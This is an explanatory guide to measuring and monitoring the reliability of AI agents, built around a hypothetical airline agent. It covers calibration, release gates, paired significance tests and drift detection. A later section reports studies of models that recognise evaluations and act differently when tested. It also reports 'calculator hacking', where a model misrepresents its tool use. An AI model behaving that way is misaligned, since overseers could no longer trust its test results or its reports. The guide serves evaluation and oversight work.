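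As with prompt edits, the ratio can stay at 1 when rewording breaks as many cases as it fixes, so the team should compare results case by case. The team should also check that the paraphrases keep every detail, because an agent can't book the right flight if the new wording leaves out the date.

### Predictability

An agent is easier to supervise if it can identify when it is likely to be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after every task, then compared the ratings with the results.

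To measure calibration, they sorted the runs into groups by stated confidence and found the gap between average confidence and success rate in each group. They averaged the gaps, weighted by group size, and subtracted the result from 1. To measure discrimination, they paired every successful run with every failed run and counted how often the agent was more confident in the successful one. For the Brier score, they averaged the squared difference between confidence and result, counting a success as 1 and a failure as 0, and subtracted that average from 1.

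The two agents below both succeed in 80% of their runs.

| Stated confidence | Calibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 80% | 1.00 | No better than chance | 0.84 |
| 90% when right, 40% when wrong | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

The first agent is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the airline decide which sessions to check. With the second agent, the airline could send every session with confidence below 50% to a person and catch all the failures. The second agent gets a better Brier score because the score penalises both poor calibration and poor discrimination. Rabanser and colleagues use the Brier score as their overall score for predictability.

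On the τ-bench airline tasks, all the agents were severely overconfident, though newer Claude models were somewhat less so. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 stated confidence that separated successes from failures better than chance, and only modestly. An airline that used another model's confidence to choose which sessions to check would gain little over choosing at random.

If the agent reports its doubts after the session, it has already paid the refund. To use confidence as a safeguard, the airline would have to ask the agent for a confidence rating just before the refund command and test those ratings separately.

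### Safety

The model that checked the runs for broken rules, GPT-4o, also gave each violation a severity, which the researchers converted to a weight of 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. If a run contained several violations, they counted only the worst. The safety score is:

safety = 1 − violation rate × average severity of the runs with violations

Suppose one version of the airline's agent makes a low-severity error in 1% of sessions, such as a refund that is a few dollars short. Another version makes a high-severity error in 0.25% of sessions, such as opening a booking for a stranger. Both score 0.9975 (1 − 0.01 × 0.25 and 1 − 0.0025 × 1). In a day of 10,000 sessions, the first version underpays 100 customers, which the airline can fix with small payments, while the second irreversibly exposes 25 customers' travel plans.

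The scores match because a high-severity violation counts only four times as much as a low one. The airline could choose its own weights, but it is hard to decide how much a privacy breach should count. Pan and colleagues use the same formula and warn that the severity of agent failures is often heavy-tailed, meaning that most failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic. An average from a few hundred test runs may therefore include none of the catastrophic ones. The team should report the number of high-severity violations next to the score and read each one.

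### Results for 15 models

Rabanser and colleagues applied all twelve measures to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used the 26 τ-bench airline tasks that remained after checks for errors, and GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require web browsing, file reading and multi-step reasoning. Each agent attempted every task five times.

Accuracy rose steadily over the period of about 24 months, but overall reliability rose only slightly. Most of the reliability gain came on the airline tasks. Reliability hardly improved on GAIA, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than the models they replaced. Calibration and compliance improved noticeably. Outcome consistency stayed low, with scores from 0.55 to 0.87 on Princeton's tracker. Agents tended to pick the same types of action each time but in a different order. Smaller models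 were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can find more ways to attempt a task.

The flat trend depends partly on how the researchers built the overall score, which is the average of consistency, predictability and robustness. Of the 15 agents, 12 already scored at least 0.92 on robustness, so a third of the score had little room to rise. The study also used only one scaffold for each benchmark, and a different scaffold might change the results.

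### Does greater capability make these measures unnecessary?

Rabanser and colleagues defend separate measures of reliability against critics who call them redundant because a sufficiently capable agent will also be reliable. They accept that an agent with perfect accuracy is consistent by definition, but say that current agents are far from that accuracy and that developers keep setting them harder tasks.

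Results for later models give each side some support. GPT-6 Astra's five runs on the computer tasks were nearly identical, as the critics would predict. But comparing its result on the business tasks with Kimi-K3's shows that models of similar capability can differ greatly in consistency. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports similar differences on 50 tasks repeated under identical conditions. The share of tasks with varying results ranged from 18% for OpenAI's Sol model to 46% for Anthropic's Sonnet.

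The newest evidence comes from questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models at Google DeepMind on 136 families of four closely related questions. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly in a single attempt. When passing a family required correct answers to all four questions in repeated runs, the same five models passed an average of 85.8% of the families. The highest score on this stricter measure was 92.4%, which *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) attributes to GPT-6.2 Astra.

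These figures probably overstate how often models get easy questions wrong in general. Each family started from a question that at least one of five earlier models had answered incorrectly at least once in four attempts, so the exam concentrates on known weak spots. It also tests single answers rather than agents using tools.

The critics are right about consistency at very high success rates, because an agent that succeeds in 99.9% of runs cannot have a pass^4 below 99.6%, however the failures are spread. But a high success rate does not limit how harmful the remaining failures are. At 10,000 sessions a day, the airline would still have ten failures a day, and it would need the safety measures to know whether they were clumsy explanations or stolen bookings.

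### One score or several

A single score makes it easy to rank 20 candidate prompts, but any average can hide a serious failure behind gains elsewhere, so Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of theirs. They acknowledge that anyone who reads only the overall score will not see safety, and they plan to look for a principled way to include it. Their present rule, which treats any decline in safety as a breach, is hard to apply literally because in 130 runs (26 tasks, five times each), one extra violation lowers compliance by 0.8 percentage points, which could easily be chance.

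*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) rejects a combined score and reports each measure separately. It recommends setting a minimum for each before the test runs begin. This seems better for the airline's release decisions, because nobody can adjust a minimum after seeing which version failed it. The team could still use an average to choose among the versions that meet every minimum.

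A higher score may not be better on every measure. Trajectory consistency, for example, is high when an agent takes the same steps each time. Such an agent is easier to audit, but it will get stuck at the same obstacle every time. Consistent steps are also not always necessary, since different searches can find a stranded customer an equally good flight. Rabanser and colleagues suggest leaving trajectory consistency out of the score for open-ended work. The airline could include it for refunds, where the order of steps matters, and leave it out for rebooking.

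The right minimums depend on who checks the agent's work. An agent that fails unpredictably in 10% of cases may still be useful to an employee who reviews every draft. An agent that issues the airline's refunds below $200 needs to be much more reliable, because nobody reviews those refunds before the money goes out.

### Costs, overrides and hand-offs

The airline can also use its business records to measure the agent's behaviour. Cost per resolved task is the cost of all sessions, including failures, divided by the number of tasks resolved. Suppose the old version costs $0.20 per session and resolves 80% of tasks, while a new one costs $0.18 and resolves 60%. The new version is cheaper per session but costs $0.30 per resolved task instead of $0.25, before counting the staff who handle the rest.

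The number of steps per resolved task can reveal a change that the success rate does not. If refunds used to take six steps and now take nine, the agent may be repeating failed calls or letting customers guess at the identity check. The team can judge whether a number of steps is reasonable by comparing it with a person's. *ComponentBench* (2026) tested how agents handle parts of a screen such as menus and sliders. In successful runs, agents took between 1.27 and 3.02 times as many actions as the typical person, depending on the model and how it controlled the screen.

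The human override rate is the share of the agent's proposals that a person changes or rejects. At the airline, staff review every proposed refund above $200. If they change or reject 24 of 300 proposals in a day, the rate is 8%. A fall to 4% after a new release could mean that the proposals got better, or that staff have started approving them without looking. To find out which, a second person can review a sample of both approved and overridden proposals and measure how often staff overrode good proposals or approved bad ones. Pan and colleagues liken these errors to the false alarms and missed failures that engineers track in other equipment, and also recommend measuring how long each review takes.

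A success rate may count every hand-off to a person as a failure, but Pan and colleagues treat a justified hand-off as reliable behaviour. Suppose 1,500 of the day's 10,000 sessions need a human under the airline's policy.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| All hand-offs | 1,800 | 1,500 |
| Justified hand-offs | 1,350 | 1,100 |
| Unjustified hand-offs | 450 | 400 |
| Sessions the agent wrongly kept | 150 | 400 |
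| Share of needed hand-offs made | 90% | 73% |

The new version hands over as many sessions as the policy calls for, so its overall rate looks ideal. But it has kept 250 more sessions that needed a person. Staff can label unjustified hand-offs as they receive them, with almost no extra work. They never receive the sessions that the agent wrongly kept, so the team has to look for those in a random sample of the sessions that the agent finished alone.

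## Comparing a new version with the one before

Suppose the airline's team has rewritten the agent's prompt and wants to know whether the new version is fit to release. The team first tests it offline on its regression suite, a set of tasks that it reruns on every version. It adds some tasks written since the last release, which nobody could have tuned the prompt to pass. The team then decides whether to release the version by applying a release gate, a rule that states which results a version must reach.

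A version that passes the gate first runs in shadow. It receives copies of real requests and works out what it would do, but customers never see its replies and it cannot pay refunds or change bookings. It then serves a small share of real customers, and the team raises the share if nothing goes wrong. The old version stays ready throughout so the team can switch back to it (a rollback).

The team should also rerun the suite after outside changes, such as revised fare rules or a new model release from the provider, a case Zhou notes in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (2026).

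### A release gate in use

*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) describes a gate for a marketing assistant built from eight agents. The gate set minimums for five measures: task success (80%), keeping track of earlier turns (90%), safety (95%), citing evidence where an answer needed it (80%), and a response time under 15 seconds in 95% of tests. It promoted a build that met all five, rejected one if any measure fell below 70% of its minimum, and held the rest for people to review.

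Over four weeks and more than 20 internal releases, the gate promoted 36 of 38 test runs and rejected the other two. Both rejected builds had a task success rate of 100%, but they cited evidence in only half of the answers that needed it. A gate based on task success and speed would have promoted them. This is a good argument for separate minimums but weak evidence that the gate catches regressions, because the two rejections were the first two runs in the series. Maiorano also uses the gate's own thresholds to identify severe failures, so the study cannot show how many bad builds the gate promoted.

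The airline would need a stricter rule for safety. Under the 70% rule, a build that failed 30% of its safety tests would be held for review instead of rejected.

A fixed minimum can also miss a large drop in the success rate. If the rate falls from 98% to 81%, the new version still meets a minimum of 80%. Comparing each version with the one before would catch that drop, but it could miss a slow decline in which ten releases in a row each lose one point. The team should therefore also compare each candidate with a reference version from several months earlier.

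### Is a three-point drop real?

On the airline's 500 tasks, the old version passes 400 (80%) and the new one passes 385 (77%). If the team treats these as two independent samples, the standard error of the difference is the square root of 2 × 0.785 × 0.215 / 500, or 2.6 percentage points. The 3-point drop is therefore 1.2 standard errors. Two equally good versions would differ by at least that much about one time in four.

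That calculation ignores the fact that both versions attempted the same tasks. The team can compare them task by task.

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 370 | 30 |
| Old version fails | 15 | 85 |

McNemar's test uses only the 45 tasks whose result changed, since the other 455 do not favour either version. If the versions were equally good, each change would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. The test statistic is the squared difference between the two kinds of change divided by their sum:

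(30 − 15)² / (30 + 15) = 5.0

A value this large would occur by chance about 3% of the time (p = 0.03), so the drop is probably real. The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 0.4 to 5.6 points.

Pairing results by task helps because a hard task tends to be hard for both versions, and the comparison removes the effect of that shared difficulty. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends comparing outcomes item by item for this reason. *AgentAssay* (2026) describes a tool that instead looks for regressions with Fisher's exact test, which treats the two sets of results as separate samples.

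The benefit shrinks when more results change. With 60 new failures and 45 new passes, the score would still fall by three points, but the statistic would be only 2.1 and p would be 0.14.

A test can also miss a real drop. If a new version typically changes 9% of results, as here, a test on 500 tasks would detect a true three-point drop only about 60% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about 780 tasks if the results are paired, or about 2,900 tasks per version if they are not. Detecting a one-point drop at the same rate would take about 7,000 paired tasks.

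A version should therefore not pass the gate merely because the test found no significant drop, since almost any version would pass a small enough test. The team could instead set the largest drop it would accept, say two points, and require the confidence interval to rule out anything worse. This is a demanding rule. If 20 tasks get worse and 20 get better, the scores are equal, but the interval is still plus or minus 2.5 points, which is too wide to rule out a drop of more than two points. The team would need about 770 tasks to approve such a version.

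### Repeated runs and related tasks

Some of the 45 changes may be run-to-run variation. These changes go in both directions, so they do not bias McNemar's test, but they make a real difference harder to detect. Bjarnason and colleagues warn that a reported gain of two or three points from single runs may be noise. They recommend running each task several times and calculating in advance how many runs are needed to detect the expected difference.

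With five runs per task, the team compares pass rates instead of single results. A task that goes from five passes to three counts as a change of −0.4, and the team averages these changes over all 500 tasks. If all the uncertainty came from random variation between runs of the same task, five runs would cut the standard error from 1.3 points to 0.6. But if the new prompt always breaks the same 30 tasks and fixes the same 15, extra runs only confirm what the team already knows. The team needs more tasks to learn how the prompt affects other requests.

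Treating five runs of 500 tasks as 2,500 independent tests makes the result look far too certain. The same mistake is easy to make with related tasks. Suppose the suite consists of 100 situations, each worded in five ways, and the changes within a situation have a correlation of 0.5. The variance of the average change is then 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3 times as large as for independent tasks, so the 500 tasks provide only as much information as 167 independent tasks. The evidence for the three-point drop weakens from p = 0.03 to about 0.20.

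To avoid this error, the team can average the results within each situation and compare those averages. It can also use a bootstrap, which draws many random samples from the results to see how much the average varies, as long as each sample includes either all of a situation's results or none of them.

### Checking many measures at once

The team probably compares more than one score. If the new version behaves exactly like the old one and the team tests 20 independent measures at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

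Holm's method corrects for this by ranking the p-values. With 20 measures, the smallest must be below 0.05/20, or 0.0025, the next below 0.05/19, and so on until one fails. The three-point drop would not be significant after this correction if it were one of 20 measures. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict, because it limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged measures rather than the chance of any false alarm.

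Strict correction makes real regressions harder to detect, and at a release gate a missed regression can do more harm than an extra test. A reasonable compromise is to name one or two main measures in advance and treat a flag on any other measure as a reason to retest it on new tasks. A false alarm has about a one-in-40 chance of recurring in the same direction. The team should investigate even a single violation of a hard constraint, such as a skipped identity check, regardless of the p-value.

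### How many clean runs are enough

If the agent breaks a rule with probability p in each run, the chance of seeing no violation in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when n is approximately 3/p, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After n runs without a violation, the team can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

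To show that the rate of skipped identity checks is below 0.1%, the team needs 3,000 runs without a skipped check. A clean result on 500 tasks shows only that the rate is below 0.6%, which could still mean up to 60 skipped checks a day. If one violation occurs, the team needs about 4,700 runs in total, with no second violation, to support the same 0.1% limit. If the grader catches only 90% of violations, 3,000 clean runs count as only 2,700.

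At $0.20 a session, 3,000 runs cost about $600, plus the cost of the simulated customers. Scoring the identity check with a rule costs almost nothing, so the airline can afford this for every release. Showing that the failure rate is below 0.01% would take 30,000 runs and about $6,000, and the failure could still occur in one session a day.

The runs also have to cover varied tasks. Running 500 tasks six times each produces 3,000 runs, but the results put an upper limit on the violation rate only for those 500 tasks.

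### Equal scores, different behaviour

Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, a conceptual paper on deploying language models, propose a simple measure of how much an update changes. They sort each response into an outcome type, such as answering, declining, escalating or authorising an action. The drift statistic is the share of requests whose outcome type differs between two consecutive versions:

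D = probability that old outcome(x) ≠ new outcome(x), for a random request x

The next table applies this to another pair of versions at the airline. Each row covers the requests that the old version handled in one way and shows how the new version handled them.

| Old version | New version acts | New version refuses | New version hands over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts | 255 | 20 | 25 | 300 |
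| Refuses | 25 | 90 | 5 | 120 |
| Hands over | 20 | 10 | 50 | 80 |
| Total | 300 | 120 | 80 | 500 |

Both versions act, refuse and hand over equally often, but they handle 105 of the 500 requests differently, so D is 21%. Their pass rates can also be equal. Suppose 45 of the changes turn a right outcome into a wrong one, 45 do the reverse, and 15 replace one wrong outcome with another. Both versions could then score 80%. If live requests resemble the suite, about 2,100 customers a day would get a different outcome after the release, even though all these overall rates stayed the same.

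A change in outcome may be an improvement, so Abbas and colleagues use the statistic to find requests that need inspection. The airline would start with the 45 requests in which the new version acted and the old one refused or handed over, since those may involve payments. The team should also run the old version twice and compare the results. If 15% of outcomes differ between those two runs, most of the 21% change between versions is ordinary variation.

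The statistic does not detect changes within an outcome type. If the old version refunds $140 and the new one refunds $90, both count as "acted". Abbas and colleagues therefore recommend pairing the statistic with task-specific scores for correctness. *AgentDevel* (2026), a method for improving agents automatically, bases its release gate directly on correctness scores. It lists the tasks that went from pass to fail and from fail to pass, and discards any candidate that fails the gate.

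### Graders that favour the newer version

These comparisons can be wrong if a model grader makes different errors on the two versions. Li (*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, 2026) compared 20 pairs of successive coding agents on 250 software repair tasks. The reference results came from running each repaired program's tests. Three model graders saw only the problem description and the proposed repair.

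On average, the graders overstated the newer version's gain by 2.8 points. An error of that size would hide nearly all of the airline's three-point drop. In one pair of versions, the new version scored 0.4 points lower on the software tests, but two graders scored it 8.0 and 9.6 points higher. The graders accepted more failed repairs from more capable agents, perhaps because a better agent's mistakes look more convincing.

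In 8 of the 60 comparisons, the grader's scores showed a significant improvement but the software tests did not. No grader's scores showed a significant decline where the tests showed a significant improvement, so the main danger was overconfidence. Correcting the scores with error rates measured on the older version raised the average error from 3.8 to 19.5 points. Li therefore recommends checking both versions' results on the same sample of tasks.

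### Testing on fewer questions at Meta

A full suite can be slow to run. At Meta, one run of a 519-question benchmark for a data analytics agent takes about three hours, and developers change the agent constantly. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) studied whether part of the benchmark could stand in for the whole. It used 574 runs from 52 days, with the first 287, from days 1 to 28, to set up each method and the other 287 to test it.

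They compared four ways of asking fewer questions. The last column shows the average gap between the estimated pass rate and the full-benchmark pass rate when each method ran about 200 questions.

| Method | How it works | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Draws questions at random | 1.79 points |
| Historical caching | Reuses the usual result for questions that nearly always pass or nearly always fail | about 4.6 points |
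| Fixed subset | Picks one question from each of 200 difficulty bands and keeps the set | 1.40 points |
| Adaptive testing | Chooses each question based on the answers so far | 1.03 points |

Adaptive testing relies on item response theory, which researchers developed for examinations. A statistical model estimates the difficulty of each question from past runs. During a new run, it estimates the agent's ability from the answers so far and selects the question that would add the most information. It then predicts the results for the questions the agent was not given. The 1.03-point error comes from a model that estimates several separate abilities for the agent. A simpler model with a single ability had an error of 1.37 points, hardly better than the fixed subset.

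Meta nevertheless deployed the fixed subset. The subset is known before the run starts, so its questions can run in parallel, whereas adaptive testing has to wait for each answer before choosing the next question. Every version also gets the same questions, so developers can compare results question by question. They can choose a subset of 100, 200, 300 or 400 questions.

The subset was still accurate when She and Lin applied it without changes to 299 runs of five other families of agents, with an error of 1.47 points using 200 questions. A subset based on a single day of past runs did about as well as one based on four weeks. They suggest this is because the agent was fairly mature and changed little from day to day, so a younger agent might need its subset updated more often. They recommend rebuilding the subset after major changes and periodically running the full benchmark as a check.

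The study did not measure whether any of the methods detects regressions or leads to the same release decisions as the full benchmark. An accurate average does not guarantee either. If the airline ran 200 of its 500 tasks, it would expect about 12 of the 30 new failures and 6 of the 15 new passes. With those counts, McNemar's statistic would be 2.0 and p would be 0.16, so the drop that was significant on the full suite would no longer be significant.

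Historical caching seems especially risky at a release gate. It skips tasks that have passed in every recent run, such as a simple identity check. If a new version failed one of these tasks, the cached result would still be a pass. A team that uses any of these shortcuts during development should run the full suite before release and never skip the tasks that test hard constraints.

### Saturated suites and leaked tasks

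Even a full suite becomes less informative over time. In Maiorano's study, the assistant scored 100% on keeping track of earlier turns in all 38 runs. Such a measure can still detect a failure, but it cannot show that one version is better than another.

Adding harder tasks restores the range of scores, but the new scores can't be compared with the old ones. As Maiorano expanded the test set from 59 to 133 cases, task success declined, probably because the new cases were harder. The airline can separate the effect of harder tasks from the effect of the new version by running the old version on the new tasks as well.

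Tasks can also leak into development, for example when a prompt writer pastes a failed case into the prompt or a model's developer trains on a public suite. Jarmak argues that a passing score is evidence of ability only if the solution does not depend on earlier exposure to the task.

The fresh tasks give a rough measure of this problem. Suppose that over five releases the pass rate rises from 80% to 88% on the regression suite but only from 80% to 82% on tasks written after each version was finished. Most of the apparent improvement then comes from fitting the suite. The comparison works only if each batch of fresh tasks is about equally difficult, which the team can check by running the same old version on every batch.

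### Models that recognise tests

A more awkward problem arises if the model can tell that a session is a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked questions such as whether the conversation came from a benchmark. Each model's score was the chance that it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. In the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model tested scored highest.

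The result depends partly on how the researchers ask. A fixed set of questions that worked well for one model lowered the scores of others by up to 0.08. The source of the real transcripts also mattered, since all the models rated conversations written by Claude models as less test-like. *EvalDetectBench* measures only whether a model can recognise a test when asked. It does not show whether the model would recognise a test unprompted or behave differently as a result.

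There is some evidence that models recognise when they are being tested and act differently as a result. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, report that awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. But it also cites Knecht and others, who found that when reasoning models say they are being tested, this has little effect on what they do, and Nayan and others, who found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities that vary independently.

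A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so the lack of any mention is only weak evidence that it didn't. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internal activity of six models and found that a simple classifier could distinguish test prompts from deployment prompts in all of them.

A new version can appear safer than the old one just because it recognises more tests, even if its behaviour in real sessions hasn't changed. Suppose two versions of the airline's agent both skip the identity check in 1% of real sessions but never skip it when they recognise a test. If the old version recognises half of the tests and the new one recognises 90%, the measured rates are 0.5% and 0.1%. The new version looks five times safer, although both skip the check equally often with real customers.

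### Replaying real conversations

One remedy is to build the tests from real traffic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI does this. Researchers take a random sample of past ChatGPT conversations, remove identifying details, cut each conversation off after a user's message, and have the candidate model write the next reply. Graders then count how often the replies contain each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use. The researchers use these counts as a forecast and check it against real use after release.

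In a study of about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests when asked to classify transcripts, almost the same as the 5.4% for real ones. It labelled between 98.9% and 100% of traditional evaluations as tests. The model's reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". The airline's simulated customers may also be recognisable, for example by perfect spelling or bookings that all fall in the same week.

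The forecasts were useful but far from exact. The researchers compared them with OpenAI's usual tests, which consist of difficult prompts that had caused misbehaviour before. Where both methods covered a kind of misbehaviour and its rate changed by at least half, replay correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases, and the usual tests in 7. But for GPT-5.4, replay was no better on average than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. It did better where rates changed substantially and worse where they barely changed.

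The largest forecasting error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses the browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the replay software and the live system. They estimate that the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 with a perfect copy of the live system.

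Agents are harder to replay than chatbots because their tools depend on outside systems that have since changed. Letting an unreleased agent act on the live systems would risk the harm the test is meant to prevent. For OpenAI's own coding agents, Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the tools' responses. They gave the simulator the original trajectory, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to some services. When a model was shown a real and a simulated trajectory and had to pick the real one, it wrongly picked the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without the extra material, it picked the simulated one only 11.6% of the time.

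Replay can miss rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a sample of one million. Replay also uses past requests, so it is little help in predicting what customers will ask once the agent gains a new ability.

### Shadow running and gradual release

Shadow running applies the same idea to requests as they arrive. Whenever the old version is about to reply or use a tool, the new version receives the conversation so far and proposes a next step. The new version cannot continue its own conversation, because the customer is answering the old version's messages. If it would have asked for the booking reference first, for example, nobody knows how the customer would have replied. The team can let the new version read real bookings, but the refund tool has to return a simulated result.

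The comparison is paired because both versions see the same conversation. It also covers the current day's mix of requests. The airline could calculate the drift statistic for refund decisions over a few days and have staff read a sample of the disagreements. The main drawback is that every shadowed session uses roughly twice the computation.

Only real customers can show how people respond to the new version, so the next stage gives it a small share of the traffic. Maiorano cites research on Facebook's use of internal staging for gradual rollouts, and the approach also applies to agents. The team should assign each customer to a version at random and keep them on it when they return. If the new version handled only night-time sessions, the team could not tell whether a difference in results came from the version or from the customers.

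Sending a small share of traffic to the new version exposes fewer customers to its failures but delays the evidence. With 5% of traffic, the new version handles 500 sessions a day. If it skips the identity check once in 1,000 sessions, the chance of at least one case on the first day is 39%. Reaching the 3,000 sessions required by the rule of three takes six days, and would take a month at 1% of traffic.

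Detecting a fall in the success rate also takes time, because the versions now serve different people and the team can no longer pair the results. Even if the team could score every live session correctly, it would need about 1,600 sessions on the new version to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 80% to 77%. Collecting them would take just over three days with 5% of sessions going to the new version. Checking the result every day and stopping at the first bad one makes a false alarm more likely, so the team needs a method designed for repeated checks.

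A rollback restores the old agent, but it does not recover refunds already paid or reverse changes already made to bookings. The team should therefore limit the total refunds the new version can issue during its trial. It also has to decide how to handle conversations in progress and any notes the new version has saved in the agent's memory, which the old version may misread. Finally, it should practise the rollback before each release and confirm that the old model is still available, because the provider may withdraw it.

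## Detecting change while the agent is in use

Once a version serves all the airline's customers, no other version is running alongside it, so the team has to compare the agent's results with its past results. Suppose graders score a random 200 of each day's 10,000 sessions, and about ten (5%) normally fail. If the failure rate rises to 6.5%, the team has to notice about three more failures a day among the graded sessions and then find out what caused the increase.

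### Four causes of a moving measure

The overall failure rate may have risen because customers' requests have changed. Suppose the agent fails in 11% of refund sessions and 3.5% of all others. When refunds make up 20% of sessions, the overall failure rate is 5%. If a strike raises their share to 40%, the rate rises to 6.5%, even though the agent handles each kind of request as well as before.

The agent may have changed even if the airline has released nothing. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) point out in *Test Before You Deploy* that a provider can update a hosted model, its safety policies or its servers while customers keep sending requests to the same address. Scaffolds can change quietly too. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) found that five open-source scaffolds for coding agents each averaged between 1.5 and 18 releases a week, and that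 users who noticed a decline after an update usually blamed the model.

An outside system may have changed. For example, the payment provider may have slowed down, causing more refunds to time out. Or the grader may have changed, so the agent gets lower scores for the same work.

Two routine checks help separate these causes. Each day, the team reruns a fixed set of tasks with scripted customer messages and simulated tools. It also has the current grader rescore a fixed set of old traces that people have labelled.

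| What changed | Live failure rate | Fixed tasks, rerun today | Old traces, rescored today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | Rises | Same | Same |
| Agent | Rises | Rises | Same |
| Outside system | Rises | Same | Same |
| Grader | Rises | Rises | Rises |

The team should look at the old traces first, because a changed grader distorts everything else in the table. The team can't use the two checks to distinguish changed requests from a changed outside system, but it often can use the failure rates for each type of request. In the strike example, refund sessions still fail 11% of the time, whereas a fault at the payment provider would raise that rate. The team can confirm such a fault by running a few of the fixed tasks against the live systems with test bookings.

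Causes can also cancel each other out. If the grader becomes more lenient in the same week that the agent gets worse, the live rate may not change. The team should therefore run both checks every day, not only after an alarm.

### Control charts and the cumulative sum

A control chart plots a measure day by day against a limit that it should rarely cross by chance, a method factories have used since the 1920s. The usual limit is three standard deviations (three sigma) from the mean. With 200 graded sessions a day and a 5% failure rate, the mean is 10 failures a day and the standard deviation is the square root of 200 × 0.05 × 0.95, or 3.1. The upper limit is 19.2, so the chart signals on any day with 20 or more failures.

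If the failure rate rises to 6.5%, the agent averages 13 failures a day, and the chance of 20 or more on any given day is only about 3.7%. The team would wait about 27 days on average for a signal.

The chart is slow because it judges each day alone. Two weeks with 13 or 14 failures every day would be very unlikely at the old rate, yet no single day would cross the limit. The cumulative sum (CUSUM), which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, carries the excess over from one day to the next:

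S = max(0, previous S + failures − 11.5)

The 11.5 is halfway between the normal 10 failures and the 13 the team wants to detect. At the normal rate, S falls by an average of 1.5 a day, so it stays near zero. At the higher rate, it rises by an average of 1.5 a day. Suppose the team sets the alarm at 15 and the rate rises just before day 1.

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
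| Failures | 12 | 15 | 10 | 14 | 13 | 9 | 16 | 14 | 12 | 15 |
| S | 0.5 | 4 | 2.5 | 5 | 6.5 | 4 | 8.5 | 11 | 11.5 | 15 |

The alarm sounds on day 10, though the worst day had only 16 failures. Ten days is about the average delay for this rule. With a lower alarm level, the rule detects the change sooner but gives more false alarms, as the next table shows. All the table's figures are approximate and based on the assumption that sessions fail independently.

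| Rule | Average delay after a rise to 6.5% | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit (20 failures) | 27 days | 1 year |
| CUSUM, alarm at 10 | 7 days | 3.5 months |
| CUSUM, alarm at 15 | 10 days | 15 months |
| CUSUM, alarm at 20 | 13 days | more than 5 years |

The extra 1.5% amounts to 150 more failed sessions a day across the whole service, or about 1,500 over a ten-day delay. Grading 800 sessions a day instead of 200 would cut the delay to about three days.

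The daily limit detects a sudden large change faster than the CUSUM does. If the failure rate jumps to 12%, the limit has about an 84% chance of signalling on the first day, while the CUSUM usually needs two days. Running both rules takes little extra work, but the team then gets the false alarms of both.

Both rules depend on knowing the normal rate. If the true rate is 5.5% and the team believes it is 5%, the CUSUM with an alarm at 15 will raise a false alarm about every two months. Estimating the rate to within half a percentage point takes about 7,300 graded sessions, or more than five weeks. The complaints that Rao and colleagues collected included missing baselines of this kind.

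The normal rate may also change for legitimate reasons. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026), which treats monitoring language models as a search for such change points, cites work by Helm and others on control charts for groups of agents. A fixed baseline may not suit agents that learn while in use. The airline's agent does not learn, but its baseline still needs a new estimate after every release.

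### Repeated looks and anytime-valid tests

Many teams would instead put the failure rate on a dashboard and test daily whether it differs significantly from 5%. Used once, a test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the team repeats the test each day on all the data so far and stops at the first significant result, the chance of a false alarm rises to about 19% after ten days and 37% after 100. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, calls this a trap, because a test designed for a fixed sample will eventually raise an alarm on an endless stream even if the model never changes.

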